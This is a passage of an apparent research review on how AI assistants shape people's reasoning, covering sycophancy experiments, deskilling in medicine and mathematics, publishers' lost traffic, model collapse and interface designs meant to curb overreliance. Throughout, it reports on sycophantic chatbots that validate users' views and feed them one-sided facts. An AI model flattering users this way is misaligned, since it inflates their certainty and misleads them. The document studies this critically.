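Every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their endorsing chatbot was about as sycophantic as leading commercial ones, but it is still unclear whether consulting it leaves people more self-righteous than consulting nobody.

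*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared validating and challenging chatbots on political topics, in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their view, one that challenged it, or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones made them less so. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

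Participants preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. They should have done nearly the opposite, according to the calculation above. In the third experiment, which separated facts from validation, one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant could therefore stop complimenting people, seem much less sycophantic, and still push them further in the direction they already leaned.

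### Results that point the other way

Standard chatbots, those given no special instructions, have received less attention. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that only the versions with special instructions affected political attitudes.

Conlon and Schwardmann then tested a typical assistant on a wide range of decisions. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill or rating a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning.

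The chatbot nevertheless brought people's choices closer together. Without it, the choices of those leaning in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Accuracy on tasks with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the effect, 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

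The most probable explanation is that 38 percent of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and these were the ones she was least likely to have thought of. A version instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning raised fewer of these opposing considerations. With this version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so sycophancy cancelled the benefit. It also made people more confident in their choices than the standard version did and corrected fewer of their errors, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

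These results are reassuring about money and policy puzzles, but a savings task matters little to most people's identity. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where someone's ego or politics is at stake. Their participants' conversations also lasted only a few minutes, much less than the exchanges that led people into delusions.

Naveed and Fain's experiments are smaller but closer to everyday use. In one, 200 Americans discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stronger moderation of social media with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinion rating in about 37 percent of discussions, whichever version they used. In the other, 198 people revised emails using the model's feedback, and those who used the agreeable versions did not write detectably worse emails.

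The version that put accuracy first was the least popular. On a five-point scale, people who discussed policy with it rated it 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. They also found it less respectful. But the two extra-agreeable versions were no more popular than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that people rated their more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. So people seem to dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery. If that is right, companies have little reason to make assistants more sycophantic than they are now, but they have a reason not to make them much less sycophantic.

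### One product that unites and divides

If many people defer to the same assistant, their beliefs should become more alike, as in the earlier examples of correlated errors, but if it flatters each of them, their beliefs should diverge. The same product can have both effects, depending on what a question reveals about the person asking and how easily the model's answer changes to suit them.

In the earlier arithmetic on Burn-Murdoch's simulation, the gap between two users shrank even when the chatbot went halfway to meet each of them. More generally, suppose an assistant moves a share s of the way from the position it would take with a stranger to the user's own view, and users then move a share w of the way towards the assistant. The gap between any two users changes by a factor of

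1 − w(1 − s).

If the assistant repeats users' views back to them, s is 1 and the gap between their views stays the same. People move apart only if s is above 1, meaning the assistant goes further than the user did, for example by giving her arguments for her side that she had not thought of. The experiments roughly match this. The typical assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's study narrowed the gap, the more sycophantic one left it unchanged, and the one-sided facts in Rathje and colleagues' study made people more extreme.

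The value of s depends on the question. Someone who asks when a bridge opened reveals no opinion, and the model probably has high confidence in one date, so everyone gets the same answer, even if it is wrong. Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister supplies both an opinion and all the evidence. Two neighbours who used the same assistant for a year could therefore come to agree on what a new bridge would cost, while each became more convinced that the other was being unreasonable about the bridge.

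An assistant may also pick up views that a user hasn't stated in her question. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. Researchers measured a small shift towards the user's party when memory was switched on.

None of these experiments measured fatigue, so we can only infer whether exhausted people would fail to notice any of this. They might, because detecting sycophancy takes extra work, such as asking the question again from the other side or comparing answers with someone who disagrees. The warned user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation succeeded by tracking how the bot's replies followed her own remarks over many rounds, which would be demanding for a tired person. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on bias, argues that people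 who want to save effort often stop at the first fluent answer that fits what they already think, but it does not measure this.

The people Satta describes who are worn out by arguing may also fail to notice that an assistant is telling them what they want to hear. Someone who has spent the evening arguing with relatives about vaccines may want support more than an answer. A sycophantic assistant will provide that support, and she would have little reason to question it. However, tired people in the simulator experiments often checked an automated aid more than rested people did, so this inference could be wrong.

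### Training assistants to disagree

The simplest remedy in training is to lower an answer's score whenever it endorses a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the example above, it is 0.2, which equals the advantage raters gave to agreement. With that penalty, the model would endorse the false claim 30 percent of the time, as it did before training, instead of 76 percent. Getting below 30 percent would take a larger penalty or better data.

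They have not tested this penalty on a real model, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a system picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Subtracting a measure of agreement from the scores reduced sycophancy. Agreement is hard to measure, because an answer can endorse a view by leaving things out. The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would train the assistant to contradict people who are right. On contested questions, the company may not know who is right.

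After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. Many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear decline in their comparison, which suggests that such improvements have not made the arguments assistants offer more balanced.

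Instructions can help a lot without retraining. In Naveed and Fain's tests, telling the model to put accuracy first raised its accuracy under pressure from 60 to 82 percent. But a test in which the user is always wrong can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. Suppose users dispute 100 answers, of which 80 were right and 20 wrong. An assistant that never backs down will be right 80 times. One that judges each objection correctly four times out of five will also be right 80 times, because it abandons 16 right answers and fixes 16 wrong ones. If the test includes only the 80 cases where the user was wrong, the stubborn assistant scores 100 percent and the other scores 80. A company that trained an assistant to maximize its score on that test would get one that users couldn't correct.

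The accuracy-first version may have overcorrected in the policy discussions. Compared with people who used the ordinary version, its users shifted about 0.4 points towards rejecting whatever proposal they were discussing. Naveed and Fain point out that this shift did not necessarily bring people closer to a correct view. The instructions may have replaced a bias towards the user with a bias against the proposal. People's confidence also fell in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4 percent with the ordinary one, which could reflect healthy doubt or just the effect of being argued with.

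It is also unclear whether people disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed. If the problem was how it disagreed, a company could train an assistant to do so more warmly. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-sounding critical reply affected people's judgment of their own conduct about as much as a neutral, machine-like one, which suggests a friendlier tone need not weaken the criticism. But in a 2025 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, training models for warmth made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

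## Whether reliance weakens people's skills and the sources they need

An exhausted person who lets an assistant answer her questions may find it hard to judge for herself again, even after she has rested. She may be out of practice, or the news sites and reference works she needs may have lost the readers they depended on. The evidence about skills is more direct than the evidence about sources, though most of it comes from medicine and mathematics.

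### Colonoscopies without the software

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks possible growths on a screen while a doctor examines the bowel. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without the software, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

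The experts made six fewer detections per 100 patients, which is a serious loss. But the study was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of patients before using the software and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent during and 36.3 percent afterwards, and their rate afterwards was not reliably different from their rate before.

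The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28 to about 23 percent. The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite research in which doctors moved their eyes around the screen less when the software was on, and that habit could carry over to the next patient but fade within weeks. Or the experienced Norwegians may have mostly ignored the software, which never raised their detection rate, and so lost little skill from using it.

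Learning with the software may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that it improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

### Judging the news alone

An experiment at MIT came closer to testing how people decide whether to believe a report, which has little in common with spotting a polyp. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people in the United States and Britain attend three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four captioned news pictures, two of them fakes made with AI. They then discussed the pictures with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new pictures alone.

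Talking to the AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new pictures was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an article published by MIT, Conner-Simons mistakenly says that unaided performance fell by 15 points "compared to before the study started". The 15.3-point fall is between the scores people got just after talking to the AI in week 0 and in week 4. A lasting loss of skill should also lower people's scores at the start of each session, before they had used the AI that day. Those scores fell by 6.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so they don't establish a loss.

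Fatigue could explain some of the larger drop, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People judged the new pictures at the end of a 40-minute session that could include 36 exchanges with a chatbot, and by the third session some were probably bored. No comparison group did the same task without AI. With only 49 pictures in the whole study, a few hard fakes in week 4 could also have contributed to the drop.

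The researchers also sorted participants into five groups by how they described the experience. They called 14 people "Dependency Developers", who had drifted from judging for themselves to accepting the AI's guidance. But the paper uses one participant's remarks to illustrate both this group and the "Growing Skeptics", who supposedly distanced themselves from the AI. The groups are therefore weak evidence of who became dependent.

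Rani and colleagues had removed the six pictures the AI misjudged in testing, so it was unusually reliable in this experiment and participants had little reason to practise doubting it. They benefited from learning the right answers about particular pictures, but they apparently did not learn how to find those answers themselves.

### Practice that people skip

Randomised experiments show that people can do worse alone right after getting help from an AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some people worked on 12 fraction problems with access to GPT-5, which the researchers then removed without warning. On three further problems, this group got 57 percent right and skipped 20 percent. People who had worked alone throughout got 74 percent right and skipped 11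 percent.

Part of that gap came from how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants could pass with the AI's help. As a result, the analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other group. The second experiment screened people before they had any help, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71 percent versus 77). The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

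People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 percent right afterwards, while those who had asked for hints got 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the difference, though the groups had done about equally well beforehand. The simplest explanation is practice, since people without AI had just worked through 11 similar problems themselves.

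Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect over a school term in a 2025 experiment with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17 percent. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The same paper cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people got better results with AI and showed no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

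The longest record comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of its data to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent for high-school students and hardly changed for ten-year-olds. No such difference in time appeared on supervised placement tests, where students could not use AI.

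Students also seem to have learned less. On supervised questions that the platform assigned at random, their odds of solving a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, which would lower a score of 60 percent to about 53 percent. The confidence interval for that lower score is wide, from 46 percent to just under 60, and the researchers couldn't see which students had used AI. But on unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, and it is hard to think of anything except AI that would explain both the fall and the rise.

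These experiments and records mostly show people failing to learn or practice a skill. Unlike a student who never learns to set up an equation, a fifty-year-old who has compared newspapers all her life and now asks ChatGPT instead already has the skill. Nobody has followed people like her long enough to see whether they get worse at it.

### Surveys, satnavs and calculators

Many claims that AI weakens critical thinking rest on surveys. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, most clearly among the young. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports that confidence in AI was associated with less critical thinking, and confidence in oneself with more.

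Either pattern could arise without AI doing any damage. People who dislike effortful thinking may choose to use AI more, much as people who enjoyed such thinking less were more likely to follow a wrong answer in Shaw and Nave's experiments. People may also use AI for tasks that don't need much thought. The workers were describing their own effort, and someone can put less thought into a routine email without losing the ability to write one.

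When people choose whether to ask for help, the effect of that help is hard to measure outside surveys too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Some of those who asked probably did so because they found the puzzles hard.

A 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tried to determine whether relying on satellite navigation weakens people's skills or whether poor navigators simply use it more. Drivers who had used GPS more had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the 50 drivers three years later, a very small sample, and found that those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. Heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse, which is some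 evidence that they had not turned to GPS simply because they were poor navigators.

Conner-Simons also describes the weakening of mathematical skills by calculators as well documented, but the main reviews contradict this. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators did not hinder students' mathematical skills, and that skills improved when students used calculators in both lessons and tests. A 1986 review found an exception among average nine- and ten-year-olds who used calculators for long periods. The schools in these studies had usually taught arithmetic as well. A student with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, whereas a chatbot will solve the whole word problem.

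### Fewer visits to the sources

Even someone who keeps their skills needs sources to check an answer against. Most news sites earn money when people visit, through adverts, subscriptions and commissions on products they recommend. Wikipedia finds its donors and volunteers among its readers. If an assistant reads a page and gives its user the answer, the publisher may get nothing, even though the page was useful.

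The survey and browsing data on clicks suggest that this happens often, but they don't show how much traffic publishers lose. Pew's browsing data give a rough estimate. About 18 percent of the Google searches it tracked in March 2025 produced an AI summary. If the summaries caused the whole drop in clicks on ordinary results, from 15 percent of visits to 8, they reduced clicks overall by

0.18 × (15 − 8) ÷ 15 ≈ 8 percent.

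News sites have lost far more than that. Chartbeat, which measures web traffic, found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. AI summaries became more common over that period, but they are unlikely to be the only cause. Chatbots have not made up the difference. Similarweb estimated that news sites' search traffic fell from a peak of over 2.3 billion visits a month in mid-2024 to under 1.7 billion by May 2025. ChatGPT sent them about 25 million visits in total in the first five months of 2025.

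There is less evidence about income. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, saying that its commissions had fallen by more than a third from their peak and blaming lost search traffic. Penske is seeking damages, so it has a reason to present the figures this way. Google says the total number of clicks it sends to websites has been roughly stable, with more going to forums and videos. Both could be right, because publishers can lose clicks to forums and videos without the total changing.

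Some publishers are coping. The New York Times, which earns most of its money from subscribers, passed 12 million of them in 2025, and several large publishers license their articles to AI companies. Small local papers have fewer of these options. In a working paper from late 2025, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found no sign that publishers were replacing editorial staff with AI. They also found that large publishers who blocked AI companies' crawlers lost about 23 percent of their traffic, so being available to assistants may still bring in readers.

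Reference sites depend on contributors as well as visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, and it blamed both AI answers and young people's preference for video. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese ones, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Stack Overflow had already been declining for years, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that ChatGPT sped up the decline.

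A programmer who asks ChatGPT privately may get a quicker answer, but nobody else can read it, correct it or learn from it. News has a similar problem, because an assistant can repeat fact-checkers' findings only after somebody has paid for the fact-checking. When Grok got the Minab school footage right, for example, it cited Factnameh, the fact-checkers who had traced the footage.

### Models that learn from text written with models

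Assistants also change the text that later assistants learn from. Creston Brooks and colleagues estimated that more than 5 percent of the English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 contained a significant amount of AI-written text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible loop in which one AI system reports a piece of news and others spread the report further. A mistake could then appear to have many independent sources when it has only one.

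In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each later model only on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When models are trained this way, rare material disappears first, because each model slightly under-represents it and the next model learns from that output.

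This is an unrealistic test, since developers don't throw away everything people wrote before 2022. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the original error, so it grows without limit. If each generation's data are added to everything before, it is only

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

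times the original, which never exceeds about 1.64. They found the same contrast when they trained language models. Nor did Shumailov's models get much worse when a tenth of the original text stayed in the mix.

Few researchers have tested whether such a loop narrows what people believe. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's experiment on judging faces covered one turn of the loop. People called sets of faces "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and an AI trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time. New participants who worked with that AI went from about 50 percent to 56, while a comparable exchange with other people had no such effect. The experiment shows that an AI can amplify a human bias and pass it back, but not that a second or third turn would add more. The result also may not apply to subjects like immigration, on which people have much stronger views than they do about strangers'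 faces.

In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in records of people's conversations with GPT models. They found that the variety of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. The loop could cause this, but so could a change in who used the service or what they used it for. Also, what people type into a chatbot may not be what they believe.

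*PAUSE* cites a single-session experiment in which people who had seen frameworks written by a language model produced a narrower range of ideas, even after they stopped using the model. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that ideas converge because people treat an AI's single synthesised answer as a primary source of truth. If so, the range should narrow less among people who use an assistant as one of several sources, as most chatbot users seem to do for news.

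### Do these effects feed on themselves?

*AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), a position paper published in June by Yang, Casper and 28 others, gives the most ambitious account of how these problems could combine. The group includes several researchers whose experiments on persuasion and conspiracy theories are discussed in this report, such as Kobi Hackenburg, Thomas Costello and David Rand, as well as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper argues that three mechanisms probably amplify one another: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops among people and AI systems. For example, someone who has stopped checking answers should be easier to persuade, and what she then writes could become training text for the next model.

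The evidence for the three mechanisms is uneven. Experiments have established that AI can persuade people, and that people offload thinking onto it and sometimes do worse alone straight afterwards. Yang and colleagues infer a risk of lasting cognitive decline from such results. They say feedback loops are already making ideas more alike but only "may potentially" lead to fragmentation. Even the first of these claims goes beyond the evidence. Several studies have found that writing has become more alike, but this can happen without any loop, just because many people use similar models, and the discussions of policy with six assistants did not make people's opinions converge. No experiment has yet tested the three mechanisms together, so the claim that they amplify one another is a projection.

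A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that claim. Suppose using AI costs people x points of skill, and each point lost makes them rely on AI enough to lose another k points. The total loss is

x + kx + k²x + … = x ÷ (1 − k), if k is less than 1.

If x is 6, the total loss is 7.5 points when k is 0.2 and 30 points when k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the loss continues until no skill is left. At 0.2, people would settle at a slightly lower level of skill. Only a k close to or above 1 would justify calling the decline a spiral, and no study has measured k.

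A few results suggest that k may be above zero. In the first fraction experiment, people who had used AI gave up more often afterwards, which gives them a reason to ask for help next time. In the MIT news study, people agreed with the AI more often in their messages by week 4, while they scored lower than before when tested without it just after using it. But the first effect was weaker in the better-designed repeat, and the MIT study didn't test whether lower scores led to greater reliance or the other way round.

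The steady fall in study time on ALEKS looks more like a drift, but it needn't be self-reinforcing. More students took up chatbots each term, so the average would have kept falling even if no individual student became more dependent. If so, the decline should level off once nearly everyone who wants to use AI for homework does. The Norwegian colonoscopy results also suggest that skills can hold up, or recover, when people go back to working without AI.

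The evidence so far suggests that people's skills shift with how much they use AI, and that those still learning lose more. This explanation fits the evidence better than a self-reinforcing drift does. Lost sources could be harder to recover than lost skills. A doctor can switch the software off and start looking carefully again the same day, but a local newspaper that has closed can't simply reopen when its former readers begin to distrust their chatbot.

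## Designs that keep users reasoning for themselves

Designers have tried to keep people thinking in the few seconds between seeing an AI's answer and accepting it. Some designs slow the user down, while others make the answer easier to check or have the assistant say less. Most trials of these designs last an hour or less and pay participants, so they show what attentive users do with a feature, not whether a worn-out person would use it.

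### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing puts a step between the user and the AI's answer. The interface may ask her for her own answer first, make her wait, or hide the recommendation until she requests it. Doctors have long used similar steps, such as the "diagnostic time-out", in which they stop to consider what else could be wrong with a patient.

In the best-known test, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People who faced a forcing step followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who just saw the advice with an explanation. But participants rated the most effective versions lowest, and the steps helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

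Users have much more to check in a whole document drafted by a chatbot than in a single recommendation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on such documents with 214 people. Participants reviewed five pieces of AI writing, such as an analysis of product reviews and a tidied set of council minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed, and some did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

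People who answered the assumptions question accepted reliably fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if question, but not reliably fewer than any other group, including the control group. So although the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively according to the paper's abstract, the results don't establish that cognitive forcing was better than a "Proceed" button. People who answered both questions found them the most helpful, but were not reliably better at spotting faults than the other groups.

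In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted wrong judgments as right ones and vice versa. It ranks the groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it shows higher accuracy on faulty drafts than on sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite.

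| Question participants answered | Adjusted accuracy, as reported | Adjusted accuracy, if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

If the coding was reversed, the assumptions question may have cut the odds of a wrong judgment by about half compared with the control group. Even then, the difference was not reliable under a stricter test. The groups were also uneven, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group, partly because some participants dropped out. If the less patient ones left when they saw the extra question, it would look more effective than it was.

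Other results are mixed too. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that have improved people's reliance on AI. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. The steps failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the help most.

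A more selective approach is to interrupt users only when they seem too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing a recommendation before they could decide. The pause improved their reliance and accuracy. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message for users with little trust improved neither. To use such pauses, a commercial assistant would need some way of measuring how much its user trusts it.

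### Putting the evidence beside the answer

An interface can make checking quicker instead of demanding more thought. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's true-or-false verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with two documents that participants could open without leaving the page, and participants decided whether to use the verdict or "do more research". Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

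About 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. The explanations did not reliably change either rate, but they reduced reading. Among people without an explanation, 83 percent opened everything, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one.

In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on an assistant's sources between 10 and 28 percent of the time. Those sources were links to other websites, and Warren and colleagues think that putting the documents in the same window removed much of the effort of checking them. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Participants in the new study knew that their job was to evaluate the AI, and they could choose "do more research" without having to do any.

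Every group had the evidence, so it is unclear how much it improved people's decisions. The researchers had also done some of the hardest work in advance by choosing two relevant documents and telling participants to consider them reasonably reliable. They left out the names of the sources, which many participants wanted to see. Some looked for statistics instead and trusted documents that contained them, though a dishonest source could easily include statistics. An assistant that selects the evidence for its own answer could also leave out whatever contradicts that answer.

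### Chatty answers and a button to verify them

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a cause of misplaced trust and a possible remedy. In their preregistered experiment, 477 people believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

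People trusted the more conversational assistant more and found its false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to think of the assistant this way, which removed a reason to doubt it. A chatbot can therefore gain trust by not seeming like a machine, even though people also trust machines for seeming objective.

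The study also divided participants into four groups to test a verification feature (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Another had to click a button before going on, which let them check whether evidence supported the answer. The button was optional for the third group, and the fourth had no verification feature. The icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

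The icon result suggests that the small print in many chatbots warning that AI can make mistakes may not help much. The result for the buttons is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to verify the answer did so, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with. The required button is a fairer test because everyone had to click it, suspicious or not. Because every answer was false, the experiment couldn't show whether people had learned to tell good answers from bad ones or had come to distrust the assistant altogether.

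### Saying how sure the AI is

An assistant can save its user work by expressing doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of its 100 answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 can catch 8 of the 10 errors with a fifth of the effort of checking every answer. If the assistant expressed doubt about 20 answers at random, she would expect to find only 2 errors among them.

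People respond to stated uncertainty. Participants in the fact-checking study used 63 percent of the verdicts when the AI was more than 50 percent certain and 47 percent when it was less certain. This helped them little, because Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the AI's certainty didn't predict whether it was right. The percentages were also confusing. The AI judged the windmill claim false with "31%" certainty, but if a system is 31 percent sure of one of two options, it should choose the other. The number measured how spread out the model's predictions were, which users were unlikely to guess.

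An AI's wording can also affect how much people rely on it. In a 2024 study cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI. When the AI began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hedges take almost no time to read, but a company may worry that an assistant that often sounds unsure will seem less capable than its rivals.

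### Assistants that decline to answer

An assistant can also withhold an answer it is unsure of. In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that common tests discourage this, because guessing sometimes earns a point and saying "I don't know" never does. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, but it answered almost as many correctly (22 percent).

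Users may not welcome an AI that withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports on 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions and displayed "No advice available." These participants had been told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. The other participants always received advice.

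The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received one. The 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly switched 53 percent of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained, and 38 percent if it had always advised. Among the other 340 people, the figures were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

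Abstaining seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less receptive to the AI's advice. On questions they had first answered badly, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent among those who always got advice, but rose from 61 to 67 percent among those whose AI sometimes abstained. The paper's explanation is that people who are sure of themselves find it tiring to keep reconciling someone else's advice with their own opinion, so a break keeps them receptive. The self-rated experts also reported a lower mental burden when the AI abstained, 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale. The less confident participants reported no relief, presumably because they still had to work out the decision, now without help.

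The lower burden explains only a small part of the effect. By the paper's estimate, it raised acceptance among the self-rated experts by about 2 percentage points, out of a difference of 15. How skilled people thought they were also mattered, since their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

Because the AI's advice was always sound, the experiment measured openness to good advice, not resistance to bad advice. Its implications for tired users are mixed. Constant advice can wear people out, but an assistant that stops giving advice may bring no relief to someone struggling with an unfamiliar subject.

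### Asking questions before answering

Some assistants respond to a question with questions. In a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, 204 people judged whether short arguments were sound. They spotted more of the flawed arguments when an AI asked whether the conclusion followed from the reason given than when the AI told them it didn't follow.

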